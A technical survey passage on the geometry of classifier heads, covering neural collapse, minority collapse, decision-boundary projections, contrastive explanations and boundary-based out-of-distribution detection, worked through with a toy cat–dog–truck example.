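In generalised collapse, the features of each class gather at their average, the weight vectors form a softmax code, and the features line up with the weights. Jiang and colleagues study it in the free-feature model of the previous section, with the lengths of features and weights fixed at 1 and the logits divided by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, only the smallest margin in the training set matters, and they prove that the weights that maximise it are a softmax code. Their proof that features and weights line up covers only two dimensions or at most d + 1 classes. A ResNet18 with ten features, trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, approached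 all three properties at low temperatures. Ordinary training does not fix the lengths, and when weight decay was used instead, the lengths and spacing were unequal once there were many classes.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, start from pairs of classes instead and minimise the largest cosine between any two weight vectors. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the two definitions have the same solutions. Gao and colleagues also derive a useful identity. If the features have collapsed onto weight vectors of length ρ, the margin of class i over class j is

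ρ² − w_i · w_j

so the more similar two weight vectors are, the narrower the margin between their classes.

Crowding also changes which decision regions touch. In a simplex frame, each region touches all K − 1 others. In a regular ten-sided polygon, each region is a 36-degree wedge that touches only its two neighbours. Projecting a class average onto the boundary with a class three places away gives a point where the two logits tie but the classes in between score higher, so the decision does not switch from the first class to the other there.

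### How depth can replace a simplex frame

A feature space with enough dimensions for a simplex frame may still not produce one. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies the free-feature model with L weight matrices, including the head, between the features and the logits. With L = 1, the simplex frame gives the widest margins for a given total size of the weights. With L = 2 and at least six classes, or with L of 3 or more and at least four classes, other arrangements give wider margins. The simplex frame remains a local optimum, so training can end in it or in one of the other arrangements.

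Because the network multiplies its matrices together, spreading each matrix's size over fewer directions gives larger logits, and the advantage grows with depth. Suppose each matrix has a total size of 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), spread evenly over r directions, so that each direction has a strength of 1/√r. Multiplying L weight matrices and the feature matrix then gives each direction a strength of r^(−(L+1)/2), and the logit matrix a total size of r^(−L/2).

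Ten classes in a simplex frame use nine directions, while a regular ten-sided polygon uses two. When the logits have equal total size, the polygon's smallest margin is about a twelfth of the simplex frame's. But with L matrices, the polygon's logits are (9/2)^(L/2) times as large, a factor of 9.5 for L = 3 and 20 for L = 4. The polygon therefore has the wider margin from L = 4 onwards. Garrod and colleagues prove, for a restricted but natural set of solutions, that the polygon is the best arrangement as L goes to infinity, however many dimensions are available. Greater depth thus moves the optimum from the simplex frame to the polygon, which is the two-dimensional softmax code.

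Width has the opposite effect to depth. In a wide network with random starting weights, the first training steps move the logits towards a simplex frame, and the network may settle there. Garrod and colleagues tested both effects by adding fully connected layers to the end of a ResNet-20. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the effective rank of the average logits per class fell as they added layers and generally rose as they made the layers wider. Models with lower rank also tended to do worse on new images.

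These results are consistent with the proof by Súkeník and colleagues that near-complete collapse is optimal in very deep residual networks. A residual block only adds to its input, so weak directions survive, whereas a plain layer multiplies its whole input and can weaken them further. Garrod and colleagues suggest that skip connections may be a major reason why collapse is so common. Anyone interpreting a classifier that ends in several plain layers should therefore check its effective rank before assuming that its classes are evenly spaced.

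### Unequal classes

If some classes have far more training examples than others, the weight vectors of the small classes move together. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, trace this to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. A training step moves w_k in the direction

(sum over inputs of class k of (1 − p_k) h) − (sum over all other inputs of p_k h)

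The first sum pulls the weight vector towards the features of its own class, and the second pushes it away from the features of the others. Suppose seven classes have 5,000 images each, three have 5 each, and every probability starts at 0.1. For a small class, the coefficients in the first sum add up to 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, while those for the large classes in the second sum add up to 35,000 × 0.1 = 3,500. The push from the large classes is the same for all three small classes, so their weight vectors move in nearly the same direction.

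In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) used a free-feature model to predict that the weight vectors of small classes merge when the imbalance is large enough. They named this minority collapse, and observed it only after predicting it. With ten balanced classes, the cosine between any two weight vectors is −0.11. As the imbalance ratio grows, the average cosine among the small classes rises, and at a finite ratio it reaches 1. The vectors also have equal lengths at that point, so they are identical. The finite threshold comes from numerical solutions; the theorem covers only the limit of infinite imbalance.

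Fang and colleagues then trained VGG and ResNet networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three, five or seven large classes out of ten. The small classes' weight vectors became parallel once the imbalance was large enough, and in the limiting case their lengths varied by at most 0.014 per cent. In another experiment, they kept five or six images in each small class and enlarged only the other classes. When each large class had 1,000 times as many images as each small one, accuracy on the small classes had fallen, even though they had as many training images as before.

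The boundary between two small classes disappears when their weight vectors merge. Its normal w_i − w_j shrinks to zero, so the distance formula divides by zero, and without biases the two classes have equal probabilities for every input. If their biases differ, the class with the larger bias has the higher probability for every input. A large class's boundaries with the small classes coincide, so the head can still separate large classes from small ones but cannot distinguish the small ones from each other.

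Boundaries between large and small classes can shift well before this point, because in the usual theory of imbalanced training large classes have longer weight vectors. Suppose a large class has the vector (2, 0), a small class has (0, 1), and the biases are zero. Their scores are equal along the direction (1, 2), which is 63 degrees from the large class's vector and 27 degrees from the small one's, so more than half of the angle between the vectors falls on the large class's side of the boundary.

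Yang, Chen and colleagues avoid the merger by fixing the head as a simplex frame before training. In the free-feature model, the features then collapse onto that frame regardless of class sizes. The head's even spacing is chosen in advance, so it contains no information about the data.

### Related classes

Pearce and colleagues attribute the weakly positive cosines between related classes, such as dog breeds, to features that the classes share.

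Such cosines are meaningful only after centring. In the toy head, the cat and dog vectors have a cosine of 0.8, or 0.69 after centring. Adding (0, 0, 5) to all three class weight vectors changes no prediction and no centred cosine, but it raises the uncentred cosine of cat and dog from 0.8 to 0.97 and that of cat and truck from −0.95 to 0.60.

Even after centring, the average cosine is no evidence of a simplex frame. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that K centred vectors of equal length always have an average cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1), because they sum to zero. In the cross of four vectors, for example, four pairs have a cosine of 0 and two have −1, so the average is −1/3, as in a simplex frame of four. Abrahao withdrew earlier claims that rested on this average. The two arrangements differ in the spread of their individual cosines, which the angle error of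 the previous section captures.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether similarity between weight vectors reflects similarity between the classes. They trained a ResNet18 with only two features on cars, cats, dogs and trucks. The best arrangement of the four weight vectors is a cross, but the theory does not determine which class goes on which arm. In all five runs, cat and dog ended up on neighbouring arms. When they fixed the head with cat and dog on opposite arms, test accuracy was 89.95 per cent, against 91.90 and 92.13 per cent for the two layouts that made them neighbours. The learned placement therefore reflects a property of the images that also helps the network classify new ones.

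A high cosine between the weight vectors of two dog breeds means that features which raise one logit tend to raise the other, relative to the remaining classes. The cosine alone isn't enough to identify those features, which could be the shape of the ears or the grass in the background. Minority collapse also produces high cosines between unrelated classes that have too few examples, so a high cosine isn't proof that two classes are similar. In a crowded feature space, every class has near neighbours. If ten weight vectors form a regular polygon, neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.81 whatever the classes are, so only which classes are neighbours can be informative.

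The length of training also matters. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three artificial languages in which they knew exactly what the inputs had in common. The simplest has two colours and four shapes, which give eight labels such as "red circle". Each of its 800 inputs consists of a unique number, a variant of a colour such as dark red, and a variant of a shape. The labels themselves do not indicate that a red circle and a red square are related.

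Zhao and colleagues computed the similarity between the feature vectors of every pair of inputs at intervals during 10,000 epochs of training. They compared these similarities with two templates, one based on the number of shared attributes and the other only on whether the labels match. Around epoch 30, the similarities followed the shared-attribute template, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. This correlation later weakened, and the similarities moved towards the label template. The early match with shared attributes also appeared when they compared only inputs with different labels, so it was not a by-product of identical labels.

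The other two languages, with 100 and 16 labels and more complex grammars, showed the same rise and decline. In the third language, traces of the shared categories remained at the end of training, especially in narrow models. A lack of similarity in the last feature space is therefore weak evidence that a network never represented the relation, because longer training may have removed the similarity there. Zhao and colleagues found that it can remain visible in earlier layers.

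### Language models as classifiers

A language model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow a text. Its last layer stores one output vector per token, also called an unembedding vector, and computes the token's score as the dot product of that vector with the feature vector of the text so far. Each token is therefore a class, and its output vector is the class's weight vector. The difference between two output vectors is normal to the boundary between their tokens.

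Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, tested whether language models collapse as image classifiers do. They measured the features token by token and found only partial collapse. Abrahao argues that larger models or longer training would not complete it, because the remaining spread holds information about the context that the model needs.

Abrahao examined 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on Wikipedia text. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each token, Abrahao collected feature vectors from the second-to-last layer at every position where that token came next. Abrahao then sorted the tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their average vectors and split the total variance into three parts.

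| Source of variance | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–10% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

The shares hardly changed when the number of tokens rose from about 500 to about 25,000, and they showed no consistent trend with model size. Full collapse would reduce the first row to zero.

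A short inequality explains why it cannot. Take two tokens a and b from one category. Let q be the probability of a when the choice is between these two, q̄ its average over contexts, and I the information that the context provides about the choice, in natural units. Abrahao proves that

variance of the margin between a and b ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I

If both tokens are equally likely on average and I is 0.3, the variance must be at least 1.2. The margin can vary only if the feature vectors vary along the boundary normal w_a − w_b, so a model that uses context to choose between two tokens must keep some spread in that direction. The inequality held for all 286 pairs that Abrahao checked, but the median variance was 21 times the required minimum, so the bound gives little indication of the spread's actual size. The spread helps interpretation because a text's position relative to a token boundary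 can provide information about that particular text.

Weight decay penalises each token's output vector separately, so a component shared by a whole category adds more to the penalty when the category contains more tokens. Abrahao predicts from this that larger categories have shorter average output vectors. The correlation between category size and the length of the average vector was negative in all 24 combinations of model, sample and grouping, with a median of −0.54. A short average vector can therefore reflect a category's large size and need not mean that the category is rare or unimportant. Abrahao did not retrain models without weight decay, so it is unconfirmed that weight decay causes the correlation.

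Models trained on natural text also depart from the pattern found with artificial languages. In Pythia, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps and fell to about 5 to 7 per cent by mid-training. In four of six model sizes it then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2 showed a similar peak, dip and partial recovery. Zhao and colleagues repeated a fixed set of inputs thousands of times, each with one correct label, whereas language models are mostly trained on new text that could continue in several ways. The eventual loss of shared structure in their experiments is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary language models will behave.

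### Classes that can never win

With more classes than dimensions, a class can have an empty decision region. Add a fourth class, fox, to the toy head, with weight vector (1, 1, 0) and no bias. This vector is a weighted average of the other three:

fox = 3/7 cat + 3/7 dog + 1/7 truck

Because logits are linear, the fox logit is a weighted average of the other three, with the same weights for every input. For the photograph with h = (3, 1, 4), it is 3/7 × 7 + 3/7 × 5 + 1/7 × (−8) = 4. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so no feature vector makes fox the sole top choice. Fox still has ordinary boundaries with cat, dog and truck, but on the fox side of any one of them, another class scores at least as high as fox.

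Class k has no decision region of its own if w_k is a weighted average of the other weight vectors and b_k is no larger than the same average of their biases. If the other biases are zero, a positive b_k gives the class a region around the origin. A longer weight vector can also give it a region. When all weight vectors are distinct and equally long and all biases are zero, each class k has the highest logit at h = w_k. Classes with short weight vectors are therefore the ones at risk of having no region, especially when there are many other classes.

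A class with an empty decision region can still have a nonzero probability. The fox probability reaches 0.27 when the first two features are both about 0.16, where cat and dog have 0.31 each. A language model that always picks the most probable token would never produce a token whose region is empty, but one that samples from the probabilities could.

In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public language and translation models for tokens that can never receive the highest score, whatever the input, and found them in 13. These tokens were very infrequent and unlikely to affect output quality. Earlier work had found such tokens in small language models.

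| Measured arrangement (centred weights) | What one can read from the weights |
| --- | --- |
| All cosines close to −1/(K − 1) | No class is closer to one class than to another; similarity may still exist in earlier layers |
| Effective rank well below K − 1 | Which classes are neighbours may be informative, but having close neighbours is not |
| A few positive cosines, enough examples per class | These classes share features, which remain to be identified |
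| Nearly identical vectors for small classes | Probably too few examples; the boundary normal is unreliable |
| A vector that is an average of the others, without a higher bias | The class never wins, and its boundaries mark no change of decision in its favour |

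## Projecting a representation onto a class boundary

A comparison between two classes uses only a small part of a feature vector h. The literature uses "projection" both for isolating that part and for deleting it. Moving h to the nearest point on the cat–dog boundary deletes everything the head uses to tell cat from dog, while projecting h onto the boundary's normal keeps only that information. Removing the invisible subspace keeps everything that affects any margin.

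### Three operations and their formulas

Let n = w_i − w_j be the boundary normal and m = z_i − z_j the margin at h. Going the distance |m|/|n| from h along the normal, towards the boundary, leads to the boundary point:

p = h − (m / |n|²) n

For the photograph and the cat–dog boundary, p = (3, 1, 4) − (1, −1, 0) = (2, 2, 4).

Projection onto the normal gives a single number,

s = (n · h) / |n|

which is 1.41 for the photograph. Written as a vector, the same projection is (n · h / |n|²) n = (1, −1, 0). Without biases, this vector is exactly what the boundary point lacks: (2, 2, 4) + (1, −1, 0) = (3, 1, 4). With biases, s measures the position of h from the origin and not from the boundary, and one has to add (b_i − b_j)/|n| to get the signed distance.

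Removing the invisible subspace involves all classes at once. Let C be the matrix whose rows are the centred class weight vectors, and C⁺ its pseudo-inverse. The visible part of h is

h_vis = C⁺C h

which is (3, 1, 0) for the photograph. Without the centring, a component shared by all the class weight vectors would count as visible, although it affects no margin.

| Operation | Result | Cat–dog margin | Cat–truck margin |
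| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (3, 1, 4) | 2 | 15 |
| Boundary point | (2, 2, 4) | 0 | 14 |
| Projection onto the normal | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Removal of the invisible subspace | (3, 1, 0) | 2 | 15 |

Only the last operation preserves every margin. The vector (1, −1, 0) has logits of 1 for cat, −1 for dog and 0 for truck, so truck now ranks above dog. Such a vector is useful only for comparing cat with dog.

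### Dividing the margin among the coordinates

The boundary point p can be used to measure how much each feature contributes to the margin at h. A feature's coordinate share is its entry in w_i − w_j times its entry in h − p. For the photograph, both vectors are (1, −1, 0), so the shares are 1, 1 and 0. The third feature's share is 0 because that feature doesn't affect the margin. The shares add up to the margin of 2 because their sum, (w_i − w_j) · (h − p), is the margin at h minus the margin at p, and the margin at p is zero.

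In *Invertible Network for Classification and Biomarker Selection for ASD*, Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019) ranked the inputs of a linear classifier by the absolute values of these products, then extended the idea to invertible networks to find brain connections associated with autism.

For a linear head, however, the shares say less about an individual input than they seem to. Since h − p is always a multiple of n, the share of feature k is

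share_k = m n_k² / |n|²

The fraction n_k²/|n|² is the same for every input, so the cat–dog margin is always split equally between the first two features. For example, another cat photograph, with h = (2, 1.5, 2), has a margin of 0.5 and shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The shares therefore describe the boundary, and the only information they give about a photograph is the size of its margin.

A fixed reference point r on the boundary avoids this. The products n_k (h_k − r_k) still add up to the margin, but their proportions now depend on the input. A natural choice is the point midway between the cat and dog averages of the toy training set, which is (2, 2, 2). The products are again 1, 1 and 0 for the first photograph, and 0, 0.5 and 0 for the second. The second photograph's first feature is exactly midway between the cat and dog averages, and cat leads only because the second feature is low.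 The products depend on the reference point, so an explanation that uses them should state which point was chosen. They also depend on the coordinates used for the features, which the next section discusses.

### When the boundary point belongs to a third class

All these formulas except the one for the visible part use only two classes. Suppose the toy head gains a fourth class, fox, with weight vector (1.6, 1.6, 0) and no bias. (The fox in the previous section had the shorter vector (1, 1, 0) and could never be the predicted class.) The head still classifies the photograph as cat, with a logit of 7 against 6.4 for fox and 5 for dog. But at the cat–dog boundary point (2, 2, 4), cat and dog tie at 6 and fox scores 6.4. The head therefore classifies this point as fox, and it would be wrong to present it as the borderline case between cat and dog.

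Choosing another point on that boundary does not help. Wherever the cat and dog logits are equal, the first two features share some value t, and the logits are 3t for cat and dog, 3.2t for fox and −4t for truck. Fox has the highest logit if t is positive, and truck does if t is negative, so the cat and dog regions touch only at t = 0, where all four logits are equal.

The pairwise formula also gets the distance wrong. It puts the photograph 1.41 from the cat–dog boundary, but the nearest feature vector at which dog ties for the highest score is 1.94 away, at about (1.38, 2.08, 4) on the dog–fox boundary. The nearest change of decision is to fox, 0.83 away.

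The pairwise distance is a lower bound on the distance to the other class's region. To win, class j must outscore every other class, not only class i, so its region lies inside the half-space where it outscores i and can be no closer than that half-space. The bound is exact when no third class scores higher than the tied pair at the boundary point p, which can be checked with one more pass through the head, using p in place of h. This condition always holds for the nearest of the K − 1 boundaries. But the formula also gives a distance of 3 from the photograph to the boundary with the old fox, although no step of any length would make that class win.

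Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, prove the lower bound and show that it is exact for the nearest boundary. They also state that decision regions in the last feature space are generally non-convex, which they say makes the exact distance hard to compute. This is wrong for a linear head and contradicts their own proof, which defines the region of a class as the set where that class scores higher than each of the others. That set is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. The set of all feature vectors with some decision other than cat can be non-convex, because it is a union of regions.

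The theorem still holds, because its proof does not use non-convexity. The exact distance has no simple formula, but only because many inequalities apply at once. Finding it means minimising |h′ − h|² subject to K − 1 linear inequalities. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard solvers can handle it.

Liu and Qin compared their distance formula with an iterative search for the nearest vector of the target class, which took about a second per image and class. The two distances differed by less than 1.5 per cent. The search can only overestimate the true distance and the formula can only underestimate it, so the true distance lies between the two results.

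Such close agreement is expected when classes are evenly spaced. In a simplex frame with an aligned head, the boundary point of a class average is the midpoint between two averages, where all other classes score lower, so all pairwise distances from the averages are exact. They are no longer all exact when classes are crowded. If ten class weight vectors form a regular polygon and the averages have length r, the formula gives a distance of 0.59 r from a class average to the region of a class two places away, but the actual distance is 0.81 r. The 1.5 per cent figure should therefore not be applied to heads with many crowded classes.

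### Why this label rather than that one

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) therefore explains why a text classifier predicted one class, the fact, rather than another, the foil. It replaces h with C(h), the projection of h onto the normal to the boundary between the two classes, using the vector form given above. This removes every component of h that supports fact and foil equally.

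To find out which properties of a text matter for the comparison, they intervene on a property, for instance by masking a word or deleting a concept from the feature vector, and measure the effect. If p_i and p_j are the probabilities of fact and foil before the intervention, and q_i and q_j those after it, then

contrast = p_i / (p_i + p_j) − q_i / (q_i + q_j)

Each fraction is the probability the fact would have if only two classes existed. It equals 1/(1 + exp(−m)), so it depends only on the margin m. For the cat photograph, the fraction is 0.88. Lowering the first feature from 3 to 1 reduces the cat–dog margin to zero and the fraction to 0.5, so the contrast is 0.38.

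The projection does not change the margin, so the contrast is the same with or without it, and anyone can reproduce the measure from the logits. The findings below therefore come from the interventions and from comparing two classes at a time.

Jacovi and colleagues' main test uses natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained transformer, on the MultiNLI dataset to 90.1 per cent accuracy. As a check, they first trained a version on texts with inserted words that gave away the label, and the measure ranked those words highest.

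They then examined three shortcuts known from earlier work. The first is overlap, where every content word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The second is the hypothesis-only property, where a model given only the hypothesis still predicts the correct label. The third is a negation in the hypothesis. For the first two, they deleted from the feature vector every direction that a linear classifier could use to recognise the property. Deletion gave no clear result for negation, so they rewrote 90 entailment and 90 neutral hypotheses by hand to include a negation without changing the meaning.

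| Property | Evidence for | Contrast with the two alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap | entailment | neutral 0.433, contradiction 0.006 |
| Hypothesis-only | entailment | neutral −0.031, contradiction −0.005 |
| Negation | contradiction | entailment 0.195, neutral 0.051 |

Removing word overlap takes away much of the model's preference for entailment over neutral, but barely changes its preference for entailment over contradiction. An explanation that only listed overlap as a reason for entailment would miss this difference. The training task, MultiNLI, makes the pattern plausible, since 64 per cent of its examples with full overlap are entailments, 30 per cent are contradictions and only 7 per cent are neutral. The hypothesis-only property had little effect on MultiNLI, but on the related dataset SNLI its contrast was 0.505 against contradiction and 0.463 against neutral.

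A contrast near zero is ambiguous because the measure changes little when one class is far ahead. If an intervention lowers a margin from 10 to 6, the two-class probability falls by only 0.002. The 0.006 contrast could mean that overlap plays no part in separating entailment from contradiction, or that the margin was so large that reducing it barely changed the probability. Reporting the change in the margin itself would distinguish these cases.

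Jacovi and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting a concept from the last feature vector tests only whether the final layer uses it. If the output doesn't change, an earlier layer may still have used the concept to compute the features. The deletion also removes only the information about the concept that a linear classifier can find.

In a second case study, a model classifies biographies into 27 professions. Removing gender from the representation had by far its largest effect on the choice of paralegal over attorney, with a contrast of 0.804, followed by professor over teacher, with 0.225. In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys are men. Masking names and pronouns in the text also affected paralegal predictions most strongly against attorney, but the contrast was only 0.105. The paralegal–attorney comparison was the most dependent on gender under both interventions,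 but the size of the effect differed almost eightfold, so the ranking of alternatives can be trusted more than the effect size.

The projection itself matters in one further experiment, in which Jacovi and colleagues replaced h by C(h) and measured how far the class probabilities moved, using a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero if nothing changes). For attorney predictions, the divergence was 0.53 when they kept only the direction between attorney and DJ, but 2.2 when they kept only the direction between attorney and paralegal. The toy head, without fox, shows the same pattern. Keeping only the cat–truck direction gives logits of 6.6, 6.0 and −8.4, close to the original 7, 5 and −8, whereas the cat–dog direction gives 1, −1 and 0. Similar classes share most of the features that support them, so the normal between them captures little of the overall decision. It can explain why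 the network predicted cat rather than dog, but not why both classes scored highly.

### Distance and angle as signs of an unfamiliar input

Distances to boundaries have found their widest use in a different task, the detection of inputs that belong to none of the training classes. Softmax confidence alone can miss such inputs. Liu and Qin observed that familiar inputs tend to lie farther from the boundaries than unfamiliar ones, and built a detector called fDBD on this. Its score is

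score(h) = average over the classes j other than i of distance_j / |h − μ|

where i is the predicted class, distance_j is the pairwise distance and μ is the average of all training features. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar. The division is there because vectors far from μ tend to be far from the boundaries as well, whether they are familiar or not.

Detectors are usually compared by the share of unfamiliar inputs they accept when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this share averaged 31 per cent for fDBD and 61 per cent for softmax confidence over four sets of unfamiliar images. On an ImageNet classifier, it was 51 per cent for fDBD and 67 per cent for softmax confidence. A detector based on the nearest training examples came close to fDBD, with 34 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 54 per cent on ImageNet, but it has to store and search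 those examples.

Liu and Qin attribute the advantage to the richer information in feature space. The distances are logit differences divided by fixed numbers, so any information fDBD uses beyond the logits must come from |h − μ|, a length that includes the invisible subspace. In the toy training set μ is (0, 0, 2), so the photograph scores 0.59. Changing its third feature from 4 to 9 lowers the score to 0.29 without changing any margin.

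The experiments fit this reading. A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. On ImageNet, the undivided distances had an average AUROC of 86.5 per cent, hardly more than the 86.2 per cent of the energy score, which uses only the logits. Dividing by |h − μ| raised the average to 89.3 per cent, even though |h − μ| on its own was little better than chance on two of the four sets and worse on the others.

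Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, use an angle instead. Seen from μ, the feature vector h and its boundary point p_j lie in two directions, and

cos θ_j = (h − μ) · (p_j − μ) / (|h − μ| |p_j − μ|)

The score is the largest θ_j over all classes other than the predicted one. For the photograph, the angle is 22 degrees for dog and 53 degrees for truck, so the score is 53 degrees. Scaling the whole feature space leaves angles unchanged, so one can add the scores of different networks.

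The two methods are closely related. Applying the law of sines to the triangle formed by μ, h and p_j shows that each term of fDBD equals sin θ_j divided by the sine of the angle at p_j. Demirel and colleagues argue that the angle at p_j carries little information about familiarity and only adds noise. If μ lies on the boundary, as in the toy network, that angle is 90 degrees and the fDBD term equals sin θ_j.

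Across nine ImageNet networks, the angle score missed an average of 38 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, compared with 44 per cent for fDBD and 55 per cent for softmax confidence. Demirel and colleagues count the angle score as best on five of the nine networks, but their tabulated results show four, because another method is slightly ahead on ConvNeXt. No method was clearly best when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the training classes.

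In later comparisons, how well boundary distance performs relative to other scores depends on the network and the task. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked 22 scores, including fDBD but not the relative angle. On convolutional networks, fDBD was among the best scores when the unfamiliar images were moderately or very different from the training data, but scores based on the logits did best when the images were similar to it. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a low-dimensional summary of the training features reconstructs h.

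They connect this with neural collapse. The misalignment between class weights and class averages was 0.03 to 0.13 in the convolutional networks but 0.85 to 1.27 in the transformers. A rule that chose detectors from such measurements alone transferred well from one convolutional design to another. On fine-tuned transformers and a varied set of ImageNet models, it did about as well as choosing the same number of detectors at random.

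Boundary distance does worse at detecting the classifier's own mistakes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested five ImageNet networks, each on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. By the paper's main measure, fDBD matched or beat plain softmax confidence in only 53 of the 385 cases. On CIFAR-100, however, fDBD had the best average AUROC of the methods compared, at about 80 per cent against 79 for softmax confidence.

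Measuring how typical a feature vector is of its predicted class, rather than of the training data as a whole, improved error detection by 5.6 percentage points when used alone. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when the measure was combined with softmax confidence. The proposed explanation is that most class geometry repeats what softmax confidence already contains.

Successful detection supports treating an unusually short distance to the boundaries, relative to |h − μ|, as a reason to suspect that an input is unlike those the network was trained on. It is much weaker evidence that boundary projections explain the network's decisions. The largest-angle rule computes its score from the class the input resembles least. Using the nearest class instead raised the share of unfamiliar inputs that went undetected on one ImageNet network from 25 to 79 per cent. Liu and Qin likewise found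 that detection improved as they averaged over more classes. But explaining why the network classified an input as a cat requires the boundary with the closest rival class. A detector can also work without anyone knowing what a direction represents, and some of its success comes from parts of h that do not affect the decision.

### What the invisible subspace contains

ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, has a head with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. The boundary normals span at most 999 dimensions, so there are at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 dimensions, more than half of the feature space, along which movement doesn't change the class probabilities. Counting from the uncentred weight matrix gives 1,048, because that count excludes a direction that raises all logits equally, a change that softmax cancels. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*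 (2021) points out that training therefore doesn't push a network to relate such a common shift to anything in the image.

Dimensions that do not affect any margin can still carry information about the image. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes pairs of images with the same logits but entirely different content. The method combines the logits of one image with all the remaining information from a second, then computes the image that matches both. The result looks like the second image but has the logits of the first, exactly in fully invertible networks and approximately in ordinary residual networks. Most of an image's appearance can therefore vary without changing any margin. However, the remaining information includes everything the network could carry besides the logits, and an ordinary network may discard much of it before the last layer.

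Unfamiliar inputs leave a trace there as well. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and followed the average feature vector of images from other datasets. As training went on, this average became nearly perpendicular to the class averages of CIFAR-10. If the class weights line up with the class averages, a vector perpendicular to all of them gets almost equal logits for every class, so it is nearly invisible to the head. The finding is about an average, and individual inputs that point in different directions can cancel out. Still, Ben Ammar and colleagues describe two earlier detectors, NuSA and ViM, that use the part of h outside the directions relevant to classification. (ViM defines that part by the variation of the training features, so it is not exactly the head's invisible subspace.)

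These directions might also carry information about how hard an input is. To test this, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, removed everything the head can read from the representation and projected the rest onto 256 random directions, which they kept fixed throughout training. They then measured how well a held-out example's position along a single direction predicts the final network's error on that example.

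| Task | Share of variance in error explained, start | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface angles in indoor scenes | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| Filling in a missing image patch | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 classification | none | none |

In the two tasks with numerical outputs, some information about difficulty built up in the part of the features that does not affect the head's output, but in classification none appeared there. The classifier's full feature vector does contain such information. A probe fitted to it explained 19 per cent of the variance in difficulty by the end of training, though that probe could also use the part that affects the output.

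The classification result is weaker than it looks because Chandrasekhar and Melnyk did not fit a probe to the invisible part alone, and could therefore have missed a concentrated signal. The classifier has 192 features and 100 classes, so at least 92 dimensions remain after the removal. A random direction among those 92 picks up only about 1/92 of a signal that lies along one of them.

A head with 768 features and 1,000 classes may have no invisible subspace to remove, in which case h_vis is simply h. Even then, as Shin and Kim point out, softmax confidence is a single number, and for small steps from a given h it changes along only one direction out of 768. A single margin also changes along only one direction, the boundary normal, which is the same at every h. Projecting onto that normal discards the other 767 dimensions, all of which may matter for comparisons with other classes.

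## Choosing the coordinates for the projection

The previous sections calculate distances, angles and boundary points as if the features were perpendicular axes with a common unit of length. A network's outputs do not determine the angles between the axes or their units, so two networks can produce the same logits for every photograph but place the same photograph at different distances from the class boundaries. An explanation based on the nearest boundary point therefore needs a reason for its choice of coordinates.

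### The same logits in different coordinates

Let A be any invertible d × d matrix. Replace every feature vector h by Ah and every class weight vector w_k by A⁻ᵀw_k, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. The two matrices cancel in the dot product:

(A⁻ᵀw_k) · (Ah) + b_k = w_k · h + b_k

Every logit stays the same for every input. Adding a fixed vector to all the features also leaves the logits unchanged, as long as the biases are adjusted to compensate.

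Suppose we multiply the toy head's first feature by 10 and divide the first entry of each class weight vector by 10. The photograph's feature vector becomes (30, 1, 4), the cat vector (0.2, 1, 0) and the dog vector (0.1, 2, 0). The logits are still 7, 5 and −8 and the cat–dog margin is still 2, but the boundary normal becomes (0.1, −1, 0) and the nearest boundary point is about (29.80, 2.98, 4). In the old coordinates this point is (2.98, 2.98, 4), whereas the original projection gave (2, 2, 4). The coordinate shares of the first two features go from 1 and 1 to about 0.02 and 1.98. A unit step in the first feature now changes the margin by a tenth as much as before, so the shortest route to the boundary hardly changes that feature.

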